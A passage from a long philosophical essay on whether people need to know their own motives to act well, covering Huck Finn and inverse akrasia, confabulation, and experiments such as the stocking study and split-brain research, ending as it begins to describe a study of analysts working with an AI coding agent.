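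His evidence includes the notes Twain made for a reading tour about ten years after he finished the novel. Twain planned to introduce the episode by saying that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". He also added a line in which Huck, paddling off to report Jim, says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If so, Huck by then has no settled judgement to act against.

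In a passage written in 1896 for the South African part of the tour, Huck tells his conscience that it doesn't know right from wrong, because it would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up. Holton infers that Huck must already see something moral in protecting Jim, since otherwise his conscience would have had no reason to reproach him for betraying Jim.

The novel fits this reading less well. Huck says that he "knowed very well I had done wrong", so Holton has to take "wrong" to mean only what Huck's conscience counts as wrong. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. But Holton thinks moral psychology should be about people as they are, so an invented case is useful only if it is realistic.

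Holton also doubts the supposed real cases. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder cite the Oskar Schindler of Steven Spielberg's film, whom they describe as a profiteer who saves Jewish workers and regards this as weakness. But Thomas Keneally's carefully researched book, on which Spielberg drew, describes Schindler's disgust at an SS raid in December 1939, before he had bought his factory. Holton concludes that Schindler knew perfectly well why he was saving people.

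Holton gives two reasons for expecting moral blindsight to be rare. People want to think well of themselves, so anyone with a good motive will probably notice it. And sympathy tends to change what people believe, much as seeing something usually makes them believe it is there. Someone who pities a slave will find it hard to go on thinking slavery is fine.

The first reason is persuasive about people who want to be kind, but less so about people with other ideals. Arpaly describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness and then loses sleep helping his classmates. He has a motive to explain his kindness away. Partial ignorance may also be common even if complete ignorance is rare, especially if Jonathan Haidt is right that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions. The wish to think well of oneself, which makes Huck's mistake rare, should also lead many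 people to credit themselves with good motives they didn't have. Nora did this when she gave to a beggar out of fear.

### The end of the novel

Philosophers who discuss Huck mostly draw their lessons from chapter 16. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, argues that the last eleven chapters spoil those lessons. In them, Jim is held prisoner in a cabin on a plantation, and Huck asks Tom Sawyer to help free him. This would be easy, but Tom wants an escape like the ones in adventure novels, so the boys spend three weeks on it. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and they hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck complains that some of the plans are impractical but shows no concern for Jim. Tom knows throughout that Miss Watson has freed Jim in her will but doesn't say so.

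Clarke concludes that sympathy is a poor defence against a bad morality, because the morality shapes the sympathy. Even in chapter 16, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children and not for the children. Clarke also doesn't think that Huck ever sees Jim as a full person. Huck finally decides that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and doesn't challenge slavery. In chapter 16 he may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. That would have been enough to stop him betraying Jim, but by Arpaly's standard he would deserve no praise for it, because it isn't what made protecting Jim right. What he did fits both this explanation and the view that he saw Jim as a full person, so it is hard to know whether he deserves praise.

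In *Moral agency under oppression*, Hirji (2024) also doubts that Huck deserves full credit. Huck could have ended Jim's life at any moment, and he still believed that slaves are property, so even their friendship was deeply unequal.

Clarke anticipates the defence that Huck recognised Jim's humanity on the raft and later lost sight of it. Holton sets most of these chapters aside because he thinks Twain stopped taking care over Huck's psychology. Clarke doesn't deny that an act of inverse akrasia can be praiseworthy, but he concludes from the novel that people need conscious moral deliberation to guide them and to overcome bad assumptions.

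After he saves Jim, Huck reckons that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, so he decides to stop thinking about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest at the time". If he had asked why he couldn't betray Jim, he might have found a reason that applied equally to Jim's children and to every other slave he met, but a reluctance he doesn't understand can't guide him in those cases.

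But deliberation also nearly led Huck to betray Jim, because he reasoned from assumptions about property that he never questioned. Bennett suggests that people can come to question such assumptions by testing their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Huck has the right feeling but never treats it as evidence that his principles are wrong.

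### Virtues that depend on ignorance

Huck's ignorance does him no good, and Arpaly agrees that he would be a better person without his appalling opinions. In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver (2001) argues against Aristotle by pointing to virtues that she thinks require ignorance. Aristotle thought a virtuous person must know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake, and his modern followers add that she must see things as they are. Driver thinks instead that a character trait is a virtue if it systematically does more good than harm to other people, whatever the person knows or intends.

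Her main example is modesty, which she takes to be a disposition to underrate oneself a little despite the evidence. If Albert Einstein had thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century, he would have been modest. Modest people spend little time ranking themselves against others, so they cause less envy. The theory also explains why "I am modest" is an odd thing to say. Another example is blind charity, a disposition to see people's good points and miss their faults.

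Some critics reply that modest people may know their merits and simply not talk about them. A modest surgeon should know how good she is, or she may send her patients to someone worse. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) generalizes this concern by arguing that the knowledge a modest person lacks is either valuable or trivial. If it is valuable, lacking it is a defect and not part of a virtue. Someone thinking of adopting an orphan, for example, should know how good a home she can offer. If the knowledge is trivial, lacking it is no failure of wisdom, and an Aristotelian can still call the modest person virtuous. The same applies to blind charity, since parents should notice a babysitter's serious faults but can ignore trivial ones.

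But even when knowledge is worth having, the goodwill that a small mistake brings can be worth more. Einstein would have lost little by ranking himself second. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* objects that Driver can't appeal to good effects at this point in her argument, because she is using modesty to show that good effects are what make a trait a virtue. It also points out that people tend to correct a friend who underrates herself, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought she was better off mistaken. These are fair points against using modesty to refute Aristotle, but they don't show that underrating oneself is always a fault.

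Driver's examples have little to do with knowing one's reasons. A blindly charitable person is wrong about other people, and a modest person is wrong about her own merits. Einstein could have underrated himself and still known exactly why he did physics.

### Agency without accurate reflection

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), John Doris argues against a view of agency that he calls reflectivism. Agency is roughly a person's capacity to direct her own behaviour. According to reflectivism, people exercise it by consciously reflecting on what to do and acting accordingly, which requires a fairly accurate idea of what moves them.

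Doris argues that psychology casts doubt on this accuracy. In one experiment, people in a university coffee room paid for their drinks through an honesty box. They paid nearly three times as much when a picture of eyes hung nearby as when the picture showed flowers. Presumably none of them would have accepted the picture as a reason to pay. Doris calls a cause like this a defeater, because a reflectivist has to say that someone who acts on it is not exercising agency. Psychologists have reported many such influences, and people can seldom rule them out, so a reflectivist has little reason to be confident that anyone, including herself, is exercising agency on a given occasion. Later experiments with pictures of eyes have had mixed results. The argument doesn't depend on any single experiment, but it requires that such influences are common and strong enough to matter, which is harder to establish.

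Doris avoids the sceptical conclusion by giving up reflectivism. He proposes that people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, including values they are unaware of or mistaken about. Huck therefore exercises agency when he protects Jim, but someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint does not. Doris thinks people manage this with so little insight more through conversation than through private reflection. People are always explaining and justifying themselves to others, who question them and hold them to what they have said. He thinks these exchanges help people live by their values even when the explanations are inaccurate.

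Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, objects that views of this kind excuse too much. If Huck had overcome his reluctance and handed Jim over because he believed it was right, most people would blame him. But if people are responsible only for conduct that expresses their real values, and Huck's real values favour protecting Jim, then he would not be to blame.

Doris suggests that Huck may care a little about the rules of slavery. But Rudy-Hiller thinks people can follow a rule without caring about it, like someone who has kept kosher since childhood and suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to her. He concludes that blame depends on how much regard for others a person shows at the time, even if that represents her poorly. The Huck in his example is to blame although he is wrong about his own values, so the example doesn't show that responsibility requires self-knowledge.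 Such a mistake can still do harm, because Huck might have trusted his reluctance if he had understood what mattered to him.

### Praiseworthy acts and reliable conduct

A person who acts well once without knowing why may not do so again. Bennett recommends having principles because sympathy comes and goes, and principles can keep people acting well when they are depressed, angry or feeling mean. Arpaly concedes that some right actions are very hard for people who can't reason well about moral questions. Her example is voting. She thinks some of the people who voted for Hitler were no worse than average, but they reasoned poorly and were easily swayed by a candidate who promised jobs and order.

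Harman takes practical advice from Arpaly's work. Someone who is about to act without a reason she can state shouldn't assume she is being irrational, because she may have noticed something she hasn't yet put into words. But instincts are sometimes wrong, and the more complicated the question, the more it helps to spell out one's reasons.

Driver is more optimistic. She points out that a virtue is a disposition, and so reliable by definition. Someone without practical wisdom is less flexible and may be at a loss in an unusual situation, but she can still have the virtue, just as a fishing rod can be resilient even though a steamroller would break it. This seems right for people whose lives don't change much. A woman who can't explain her own kindness may be dependably kind to her neighbours for forty years, but not know what to do when she has to serve on a jury.

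If Arpaly's principle is correct, people can deserve praise for an act without knowing their reasons for it, and the nurse is a clearer example than Huck. But this doesn't answer the correction argument, that people who misread their motives will miss their faults or try to correct the wrong thing. Arpaly accepts that someone who can't tell her virtues from her vices is likely to try to make herself worse. Huck, for example, mistakes his good act for cowardice and concludes that there's no use trying to learn to do right.

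## The view that mistaken self-explanations can improve conduct

Huck explains a good act by a bad motive, and the mistake discourages him. Some philosophers think the opposite mistake can do people good. Someone who credits herself with a better motive than she had may try to live up to it, and may come to have it. On this view, people can start to improve before they know their real motives.

### How an invented reason can become a real one

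Summers uses Nora's case to show how this could happen. When Nora explains her gift by telling her friend that people ought to help those in need, she also endorses that as a reason for giving. Similarly, someone who says he bought a book because he wants to write notes in it implies that this is a sensible reason to buy books, whereas "because it's purple" usually isn't. A reason that justifies one act also justifies others like it, so Nora has committed herself to more than she realises.

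Around the next corner, she passes another man who looks just as needy. Summers thinks that if she wants to be consistent, she will feel some pressure to give to him as well. But she could decide that he isn't really suffering, or add that her reason applies only when she has cash to spare. Then he gets nothing, and she can still think of herself as someone who helps people in need.

If she does give, she may do so partly to stay consistent, which is not yet concern for the man. Summers thinks that concern can come later. In another of his examples, someone stops eating meat merely because his best friend has. When people ask why, he gives ethical reasons. Over the years he comes to see their force, and eventually they become his reasons for not eating meat.

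His explanation is now true of tonight's dinner, but it will never be true of the first meal he refused. Similarly, Nora first gave out of fear, and nothing she does later can change that. But her belief that she cares about people in need can become true, and so can her expectation that she will help the next one. A mistake about her reasons can therefore lead to true beliefs about her values and behaviour.

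Summers thinks giving reasons also makes ordinary acts more meaningful. Saying "I don't eat meat because of how we treat animals", rather than "I just don't", connects the habit to something the speaker cares about. He allows that the drawbacks of rationalisation may still outweigh these benefits.

### Acting in character

Velleman (2020) argues in *Self to Self* that people want to understand what they are doing, and so they tend to do what makes sense given who they think they are. This desire could explain why consistency would matter enough to Nora to make her part with her money.

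One of Velleman's essays builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about a robot that tells its own adventures as the story of a character called Gilbert. When someone locks the robot in a closet, Gilbert gets locked in a closet in the story. Velleman adds that a cleverer robot could also keep the story accurate by changing what it does. Suppose it has two errands, collecting batteries from the supply closet and fetching a book from the library. If it says it is going to the library, it will go there because it is disposed to make its story true. People do the same, as when someone pottering about the office says "I'm going home" to get herself to leave. Some developers hope for a similar effect when they train language models on explanations.

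The announcement works only if neither errand is much more urgent than the other. A robot with nearly flat batteries will go to the closet whatever it says, and Velleman accepts that people also sometimes say "I'm leaving" and stay. So Nora's story might influence what she does if she already has some sympathy for people who beg, but it would probably have little effect on someone who has none.

Velleman also cites an experiment in which people who predicted that they would vote turned out at a higher rate than average. He infers that some of them voted because they had said they would. Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. In another experiment he cites, shy people behaved less shyly with strangers after researchers led them to blame their nervousness on something else. This experiment is closer to Nora's case, because a mistake about the source of a feeling changed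 what people did.

Jefferson also cites studies of children. Telling children that they were tidy made them tidier than telling them that tidiness matters, and children whom adults described as generous became more likely to act generously. Jefferson thinks that people act consistently with how they see themselves partly to make sense of themselves and partly to keep thinking well of themselves. She expects the pressure to do so to be greater when they have given their reasons in front of others.

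These findings make the mechanism plausible, but none of these researchers observed someone inventing a flattering reason for a past act and then behaving better. Experiments in which people defend an opinion that was swapped for their own, and later move towards it, come closer, but they measure opinions, not conduct. The children also got their labels from adults, who had their own idea of what counts as tidy. As Jefferson points out, someone who calls herself generous has much more freedom to decide what generosity requires.

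### What else the confabulator could say

Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate often have no accurate explanation to give, even if one would offer the same benefits without the mistake. They usually know what they chose or think, and are wrong only about where the choice or opinion came from.

Bortolotti distinguishes several ways in which the right explanation can be unavailable to someone. A shopper may never have heard that a product's position affects people's choices. She may have heard it but found it too outlandish to believe of herself. Or she may have a motive for rejecting the truth, as the company director did after her workshop on hiring bias.

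Bortolotti counts the badly grounded explanation as a drawback, along with any further false beliefs that people adopt to support it. People don't always adopt such beliefs. A shopper who chose a nightgown because it was on the right may say that she chose it for its softness. If it really is the softest, she is wrong only about why she chose it. The director's false belief about Arya's confidence does more harm, since it is unfair to Arya and could count against her again.

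Bortolotti thinks that explaining their choices helps people see themselves as competent and reasonably coherent. She cites research suggesting that people who see themselves this way persist longer and plan better. In one study, graduate job-seekers who played down how much their preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable offers than those who were more realistic. Giving a reason also invites other people to question it. Bortolotti accepts that a true explanation would be more informative, but she doubts that a shopper would gain much confidence in her own judgement by explaining that she must have chosen a pair of stockings because of where it was on the table.

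Most of these benefits are to a person's morale and thinking. They don't show that she will treat others better, since confidence and persistence are just as useful to someone with bad aims. The claim that no better explanation is available is also a weaker excuse for the director than for the shopper, because the director could find one by taking the workshop seriously.

Nora could also avoid making a false claim about the past by saying, "I'm not sure why I gave, but I think people should help those in need, and I'd like to do it more often." Bortolotti objects to answering "I don't know" because listeners may take it to mean that the choice had no reason, which would end the conversation, and because it does less for the speaker's sense of competence. That is a fair objection to a bare "I don't know", but Nora's longer answer gives her friend something to discuss and states an aim that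 Nora can try to live up to. Jefferson expects a justification to affect later conduct more strongly when people also believe it was what moved them. She may be right, but the studies she and Velleman cite don't compare people who mistake their motives with people who honestly say what they would like their motives to be.

### Confabulating well

Murphy-Hollies (2024) argues in *The Know-How of Virtue* that confabulation is probably often part of how people become virtuous. In her example, someone hurries home past a person in need. When a friend later asks why she didn't help, she says she was in a rush and the street was too busy to stop. The street wasn't busy, but she believes her explanation, and it protects her view of herself as kind.

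She has hidden a failing from herself, which is the danger described in the correction argument. Murphy-Hollies agrees that some people go on doing this indefinitely. But she thinks that when someone protects a good self-image, it also becomes more central to how she thinks about her life and can guide what she does next. The passer-by's excuse implies that she would have stopped if the street had been quiet. The next time she passes someone in need on a quiet street, she can't use that excuse, and she may help.

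For this to happen, she must, according to Murphy-Hollies, be open to what other people say about her explanation, be curious about alternatives to it, and pay attention to her own thoughts and feelings and to the kind of person she would like to be. If her friend says that the street was empty, she should wonder what really made her hurry. Murphy-Hollies regards these as skills, as opposed to knowledge of facts about oneself. Together they make up self-regulation, which she calls a meta-virtue because people can use it to develop any other virtue.

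Baggini's *Bugs and features* reports a talk in which Murphy-Hollies added that people need the right amount of confidence in their self-descriptions. People who drop a self-description at the first doubt have nothing to live up to, while those who defend it against all the evidence never have to change. When what people say about themselves doesn't match what they do, they can correct either one.

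Murphy-Hollies's doctoral thesis, *Confabulating Well* (2024), argues that people who confabulate go wrong afterwards, when they deal badly with other people's responses. She doesn't think people should try to avoid confabulating altogether. *Self-Regulation and Political Confabulation* (2022) applies the same idea to politics. A voter who sincerely gives an invented reason for her vote leaves the real reason unexamined. But if she is good at self-regulation, she may come to understand her choice better and act more consistently on the values she claims.

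Confabulating may itself make these conditions harder to meet, so it is doubtful how many people meet them. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* that rationalisation tends to make people overconfident, and that it gets in the way of criticising one's own reasoning and exchanging reasons productively with others. If so, people who have just explained away a failing will often be unreceptive when someone points it out.

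People who confabulate need someone to challenge their explanations, as well as an open mind. In a post called *Confabulation*, Bortolotti discusses an example from Elly Vintiadis, in which a woman excuses her partner's violence by saying things like "all couples have fights". If she tells her friends this, one of them may persuade her that he is abusing her. But in a society where men commonly beat women, her friends may agree with her. Bortolotti accepts that whether confabulation helps depends partly on the social setting.

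### How consistency can entrench a fault

Jefferson accepts that people feel a pull towards consistency, but objects that it works just as well with bad reasons. The person who told herself that the beggar in the rain would only have bought drugs now has a reason to walk past the next beggar too. The excuse that the street was too busy applies only on busy streets, whereas the thought about drugs changes what she believes she owes anyone who begs. Jefferson describes people in this position as adjusting their standards to fit their behaviour.

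Jefferson thinks this can happen gradually. A man tells a small lie and decides that everyone lies in that situation, and then a bigger lie doesn't seem very different. Jefferson also mentions a consultant who overbills clients by an amount too small to trouble her and slowly gets used to charging for more and more hours she hasn't worked.

A self-image doesn't have to be flattering to have this effect. Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who argued in a posthumous 1945 book that some intelligent students go on spelling badly despite years of extra lessons because they have come to think of themselves as bad spellers. Lecky thought such a student misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal, namely that doing otherwise wouldn't fit his idea of himself. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, but he would like to believe that the same motive can help explain both kinds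 of behaviour. If it can, the wish to be consistent supports whatever people already believe about themselves, good or bad.

Suppose a teacher called Martin harshly criticises a girl's essay in front of the class. He does it because he is still hurt that she corrected him last week, though he doesn't realise this. When a colleague asks whether he went too far, he says that he has high standards and that students deserve honesty. Like Nora, he believes his answer and appeals to a good principle. When another student hands in a weak essay, he feels that he ought to be just as blunt. By the end of the year, he is humiliating children who never corrected him, and he thinks he is the only teacher who respects his students enough to tell them the truth. If their work gets worse, he will probably conclude that he should have been harsher.

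The same story could also make Martin a better teacher. Suppose the girl asks him which standard her essay failed to meet, and he can't say. Since he prides himself on his standards, he writes some down and applies them to his favourites as well. He notices that nothing on his list requires him to shame anyone. If he had admitted from the start that he was being spiteful, he might have decided that he was simply a spiteful man and not tried to change. Jefferson thinks honest accounts of our failings can discourage us in this way, as when someone explains that she didn't stand up to a bully because she is a bit of a coward.

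Nora's flattering explanation could also make her conduct worse. Suppose she keeps giving to men who frighten her and walking past those who don't. Because she believes she gives according to need, she may infer that the men she passes don't need help.

### Whether self-knowledge is needed after all

According to Jefferson, whether a mistaken self-explanation helps or harms depends on the quality of the reason the person gives. It doesn't matter that she is wrong about what moved her, so long as the principle she endorses is good. As a working rule, Jefferson rejects principles that can't be generalised or that ignore other people's well-being.

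"Students deserve honesty" passes that test, but it helped make Martin cruel. Jefferson also asks whether the reason would have justified the act if the person had really acted on it. Martin fails this test, because a sincere concern for honesty would not justify humiliating a child. To find this out, he has to learn about his students rather than himself, because he can't work out how his criticism affects them by thinking about his principle.

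Being open to challenge would help him learn it if somebody challenged him, but his students may be too frightened to do so. Nora's friend, by contrast, has no reason to question her explanation because it sounds so decent. People are more likely to question a poor excuse than a noble motive, so the most flattering mistakes may last the longest.

Later behaviour is better evidence, but Nora doesn't have it yet, so she can't tell today whether her story will make her more generous. In six months she could look back at whom she gave to and whom she walked past, and she might notice that most of the men she helped had frightened her.

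Murphy-Hollies wants people to correct mismatches between what they say about themselves and what they do. This requires some accurate self-knowledge, because people can't correct a mismatch they haven't noticed. Nora has to know roughly how she has behaved, and Martin has to know that he is harsher with some students than with others, but neither has to know why. Nora could still set up a monthly payment to a shelter, and Martin could still cover the names on essays before he marks them.

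Knowing his real motive would still help Martin. If he doesn't realise that he hates being contradicted, he may mark every essay fairly and go on snapping at the girl in discussions. Murphy-Hollies thinks that sharing and questioning reasons brings self-knowledge and also changes the self that people come to know. Her view is therefore closer than it first appears to that of O'Hagan, who thinks people improve by practising attention to their own motives. They disagree mainly about flattering mistakes. O'Hagan's man with the pie uses one to avoid noticing his greed, while Murphy-Hollies thinks such a mistake can lead someone to start questioning herself.

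## Whether people know the reasons for what they do

Mistaken explanations like Nora's and Martin's matter less if they are rare. The best-known argument that people often don't know why they act comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed earlier psychology experiments and added several small ones.

### The stocking display

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and, posing as market researchers, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

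Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by chance, after trying and failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments. When 378 people judged four different nightgowns, they also tended to favour those on the right. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that shoppers may look along a row from left to right and put off choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

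People also got the direction of an influence wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold and rigid in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most of them found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, although these were the same in both films. They insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Someone who dislikes a colleague for one reason could likewise come to believe they have other reasons.

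In other cases, people said something had influenced them when it hadn't. More than half of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor said the noise had lowered their ratings, but they rated the film no lower than students who watched it without the noise.

### What observers could guess

People may give a wrong reason for what they did even when they have introspective access to the real one. A shopper, for example, may be too embarrassed to admit that a table layout swayed her. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared participants' explanations with those of observers who were given only a brief description of the experiment. If participants can identify what influenced them by introspection, they should explain their own judgements better than observers can.

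Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most detailed comparison. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and estimated how much each fact had affected each judgement. The researchers measured the actual average effects by comparing readers who had seen different versions. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

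The table shows how closely the participants' estimates matched the real effects and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' estimates and real effects | Participants' estimates and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
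| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about what affected their judgements of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

This comparison matters more than the errors, because it also applies to the correct answers. A reader who says the applicant seemed intelligent because of her grades is probably right. But everyone in the reader's society learns that good grades are a sign of intelligence, so the reader could have given the same answer without any insight into her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements mainly by asking what would plausibly cause them. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may just know that this is why people enjoy parties. On their account, the only private information she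 needs is that her worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report of their reasons should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers have since adapted this test for language models. The test is demanding, because a person may use introspection to give an accurate account that an outsider could also have guessed. Still, anyone who claims that people have special insight into their reasons should be able to find cases where that insight makes their reports more accurate than an observer's guesses.

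### Bystanders who denied being influenced

Shoppers who are wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings harm nobody, but Bibb Latané and John Darley found the same kind of mistake in people who failed to help in an emergency. In one experiment, published in 1968, students talking over an intercom heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening.

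Latané and Darley asked participants in each of their experiments whether the presence of other people had affected them. In a passage quoted by Nisbett and Wilson, they report that they asked "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" and that participants always said it had not. People who only heard about the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would not affect them or anyone else.

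Nisbett and Wilson concede that people have a motive for denying that something so trivial affected whether they helped. But this motive explains the observers' predictions about strangers less well, since the observers had little to gain by thinking well of strangers. A shared but mistaken theory of why people help explains both the denials and the predictions.

Suppose a student called Dev hears the seizure, believes four others can hear it too, and stays in his chair. He later says that he couldn't tell whether it was serious. If he would have gone for help had he been alone, his explanation leaves out the important influence of the other listeners, and he may learn the wrong lesson. He might take a first-aid course to learn to recognise a seizure, and still do nothing the next time he is in a crowd. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew about this influence would surely try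 to counteract it. That would support the correction argument, but they didn't test whether people would do so.

Suppose another student, Ana, believes that only she can hear the seizure and runs for help. She says she went because he needed help, and she denies that being alone affected her decision. Her explanation is true even if her denial is wrong, and on Arpaly's account she deserves praise for running because he needed help. Being alone made his need more likely to move her, but unlike Nora's fear, it wasn't a rival motive.

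An Arpalian might add that Ana's concern is fairly shallow if it would not have moved her to act with other people present. That could lower the credit she deserves, whether or not she knew that their presence would affect her. The same would apply to most of us.

### Patients with divided brains

Some of the most vivid examples of confabulation come from people who have had a callosotomy. In this operation, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, each half receives information that the other lacks. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half does the talking.

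The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement in the 1970s to test a teenage patient known as P.S. They briefly showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the left hemisphere, which had to explain the choice, hadn't seen the snow. When asked why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. replied without hesitating that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

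The patient didn't say "I don't know" or show any sign of guessing. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that uses whatever information it has to explain what the person does. If so, feeling sure of an explanation for your own actions is poor evidence that it is true.

The case shows that a person can explain an act fluently without any access to its cause. It doesn't show how often people with connected hemispheres do this, because P.S. lacked information for a reason that doesn't apply to them. Split-brain research also relies on a small number of patients who had severe epilepsy before surgery. Such research can at best illustrate what Nisbett and Wilson proposed, which has to be tested in experiments on ordinary people.

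A later study tested moral judgement. As Gazzaniga recounts in Big Think's *How your personality is shaped by your brain’s outlook*, brain scans by Rebecca Saxe had linked thinking about other people's beliefs to a region in the right hemisphere. This raised the question of how a left hemisphere cut off from that region would judge people. In *Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010) compared three patients with a fully cut corpus callosum, three with only the front part cut, and 22 people without brain injuries.

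The participants heard stories in which someone's beliefs didn't match the outcome, and said whether the person had acted permissibly. In one story, a waitress serves sesame seeds to a customer, wrongly believing they will make him ill. Most people condemn her for trying to hurt him. All six patients based their judgements mainly on outcomes and largely ignored what the characters believed. One of them, J.W., said the waitress had done nothing wrong. After a moment he added, without being asked, that sesame seeds are tiny and don't hurt anybody.

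J.W.'s remark resembles a rationalisation, since it defends a verdict he may have reached in some other way. But the operation probably caused both his confabulation and his poor moral judgement, by cutting off information about his own choices and about the waitress's beliefs, so his case doesn't show that confabulating damaged his judgement. The patients were also judging characters in stories, and their answers don't show how they treated people. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga spoke cautiously of "subtle changes in social judgments" in such patients.

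### Whether the experiments were fair

Nisbett and Wilson raise some doubts about the stocking study themselves, admitting that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they predicted badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect and many that they didn't expect to matter had one. This weakens the charge that they rigged the results, but their studies still aren't a fair sample of everyday decisions. For example, someone who quits a job after two years of complaints about her boss may know perfectly well why she left.

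The question "why did you choose that pair?" was also leading, because it implied that there was a reason. A shopper who had just told a market researcher that one pair was best could hardly reply that she had no reason for saying so. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. But embarrassment is a less likely explanation for the students who named Tide, since being reminded of the sea is not embarrassing.

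In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also pointed out that the researchers had information the participants lacked. The position effect shows up only when someone adds up many people's choices, and each shopper made only one. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would still have picked the right-most pair. So a shopper who picked that pair and said position hadn't affected her may have been right.

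A defender of Nisbett and Wilson can accept this and reply that the shopper would need only one trial if she could observe what caused her choice. If she has to compare many choices, she is learning about herself as a researcher would. The objection therefore explains why she did not know the cause, but it does not show that she had introspective access to it.

Smith and Miller's statistical objection is more damaging. They argued that some of the tests were inappropriate, and their reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. The original correlations used averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes one reader like the applicant more, because she seems human, and another like her less, because she seems careless. If both say so, both are right, but their answers cancel out in the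 average. The correlations therefore show that people's explanations contain a lot of common wisdom, but they don't rule out that people also have some knowledge of their own reasoning. Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access to their reasoning instead of whether they have it.

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that shoppers in the stocking study were asked about the wrong cause. The shoppers may have compared the pairs one after another, switching to each new pair that seemed at least as good as their current choice. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, while their judgements of quality directly determined what they chose. A shopper who said that she chose a pair for its quality would have been reporting the direct cause correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related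 argument that sceptical readings of the stocking case rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

This is a good defence of the shopper, but it is less reassuring in moral cases. The director who hired Tim over Arya could correctly give the direct cause of her decision, which is that he seemed more confident. She still wouldn't know that he seemed so because of her bias, which made the decision unfair.

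Newell and Shanks also wanted researchers to test awareness as close to the decision as possible, since people forget. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that delay makes reports worse, but in nearly all the studies they discussed, researchers questioned people right away, often within seconds. They conceded that people might report more accurately if researchers interrupted them in the middle of a decision or trained them to observe their own thinking. O'Hagan's craft of self-attention would be a kind of training, so Nisbett and Wilson's experiments don't rule out that it works.

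Researchers also usually can't tell why any one participant chose as she did, only what affected the group. Later researchers partly addressed this problem by secretly replacing what people had chosen with something else, so anyone who defended the substitute was explaining a choice she had never made.

### Analysts who sided with their AI agents

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested professional decisions instead of consumer choices. It asked 50 data analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to make four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

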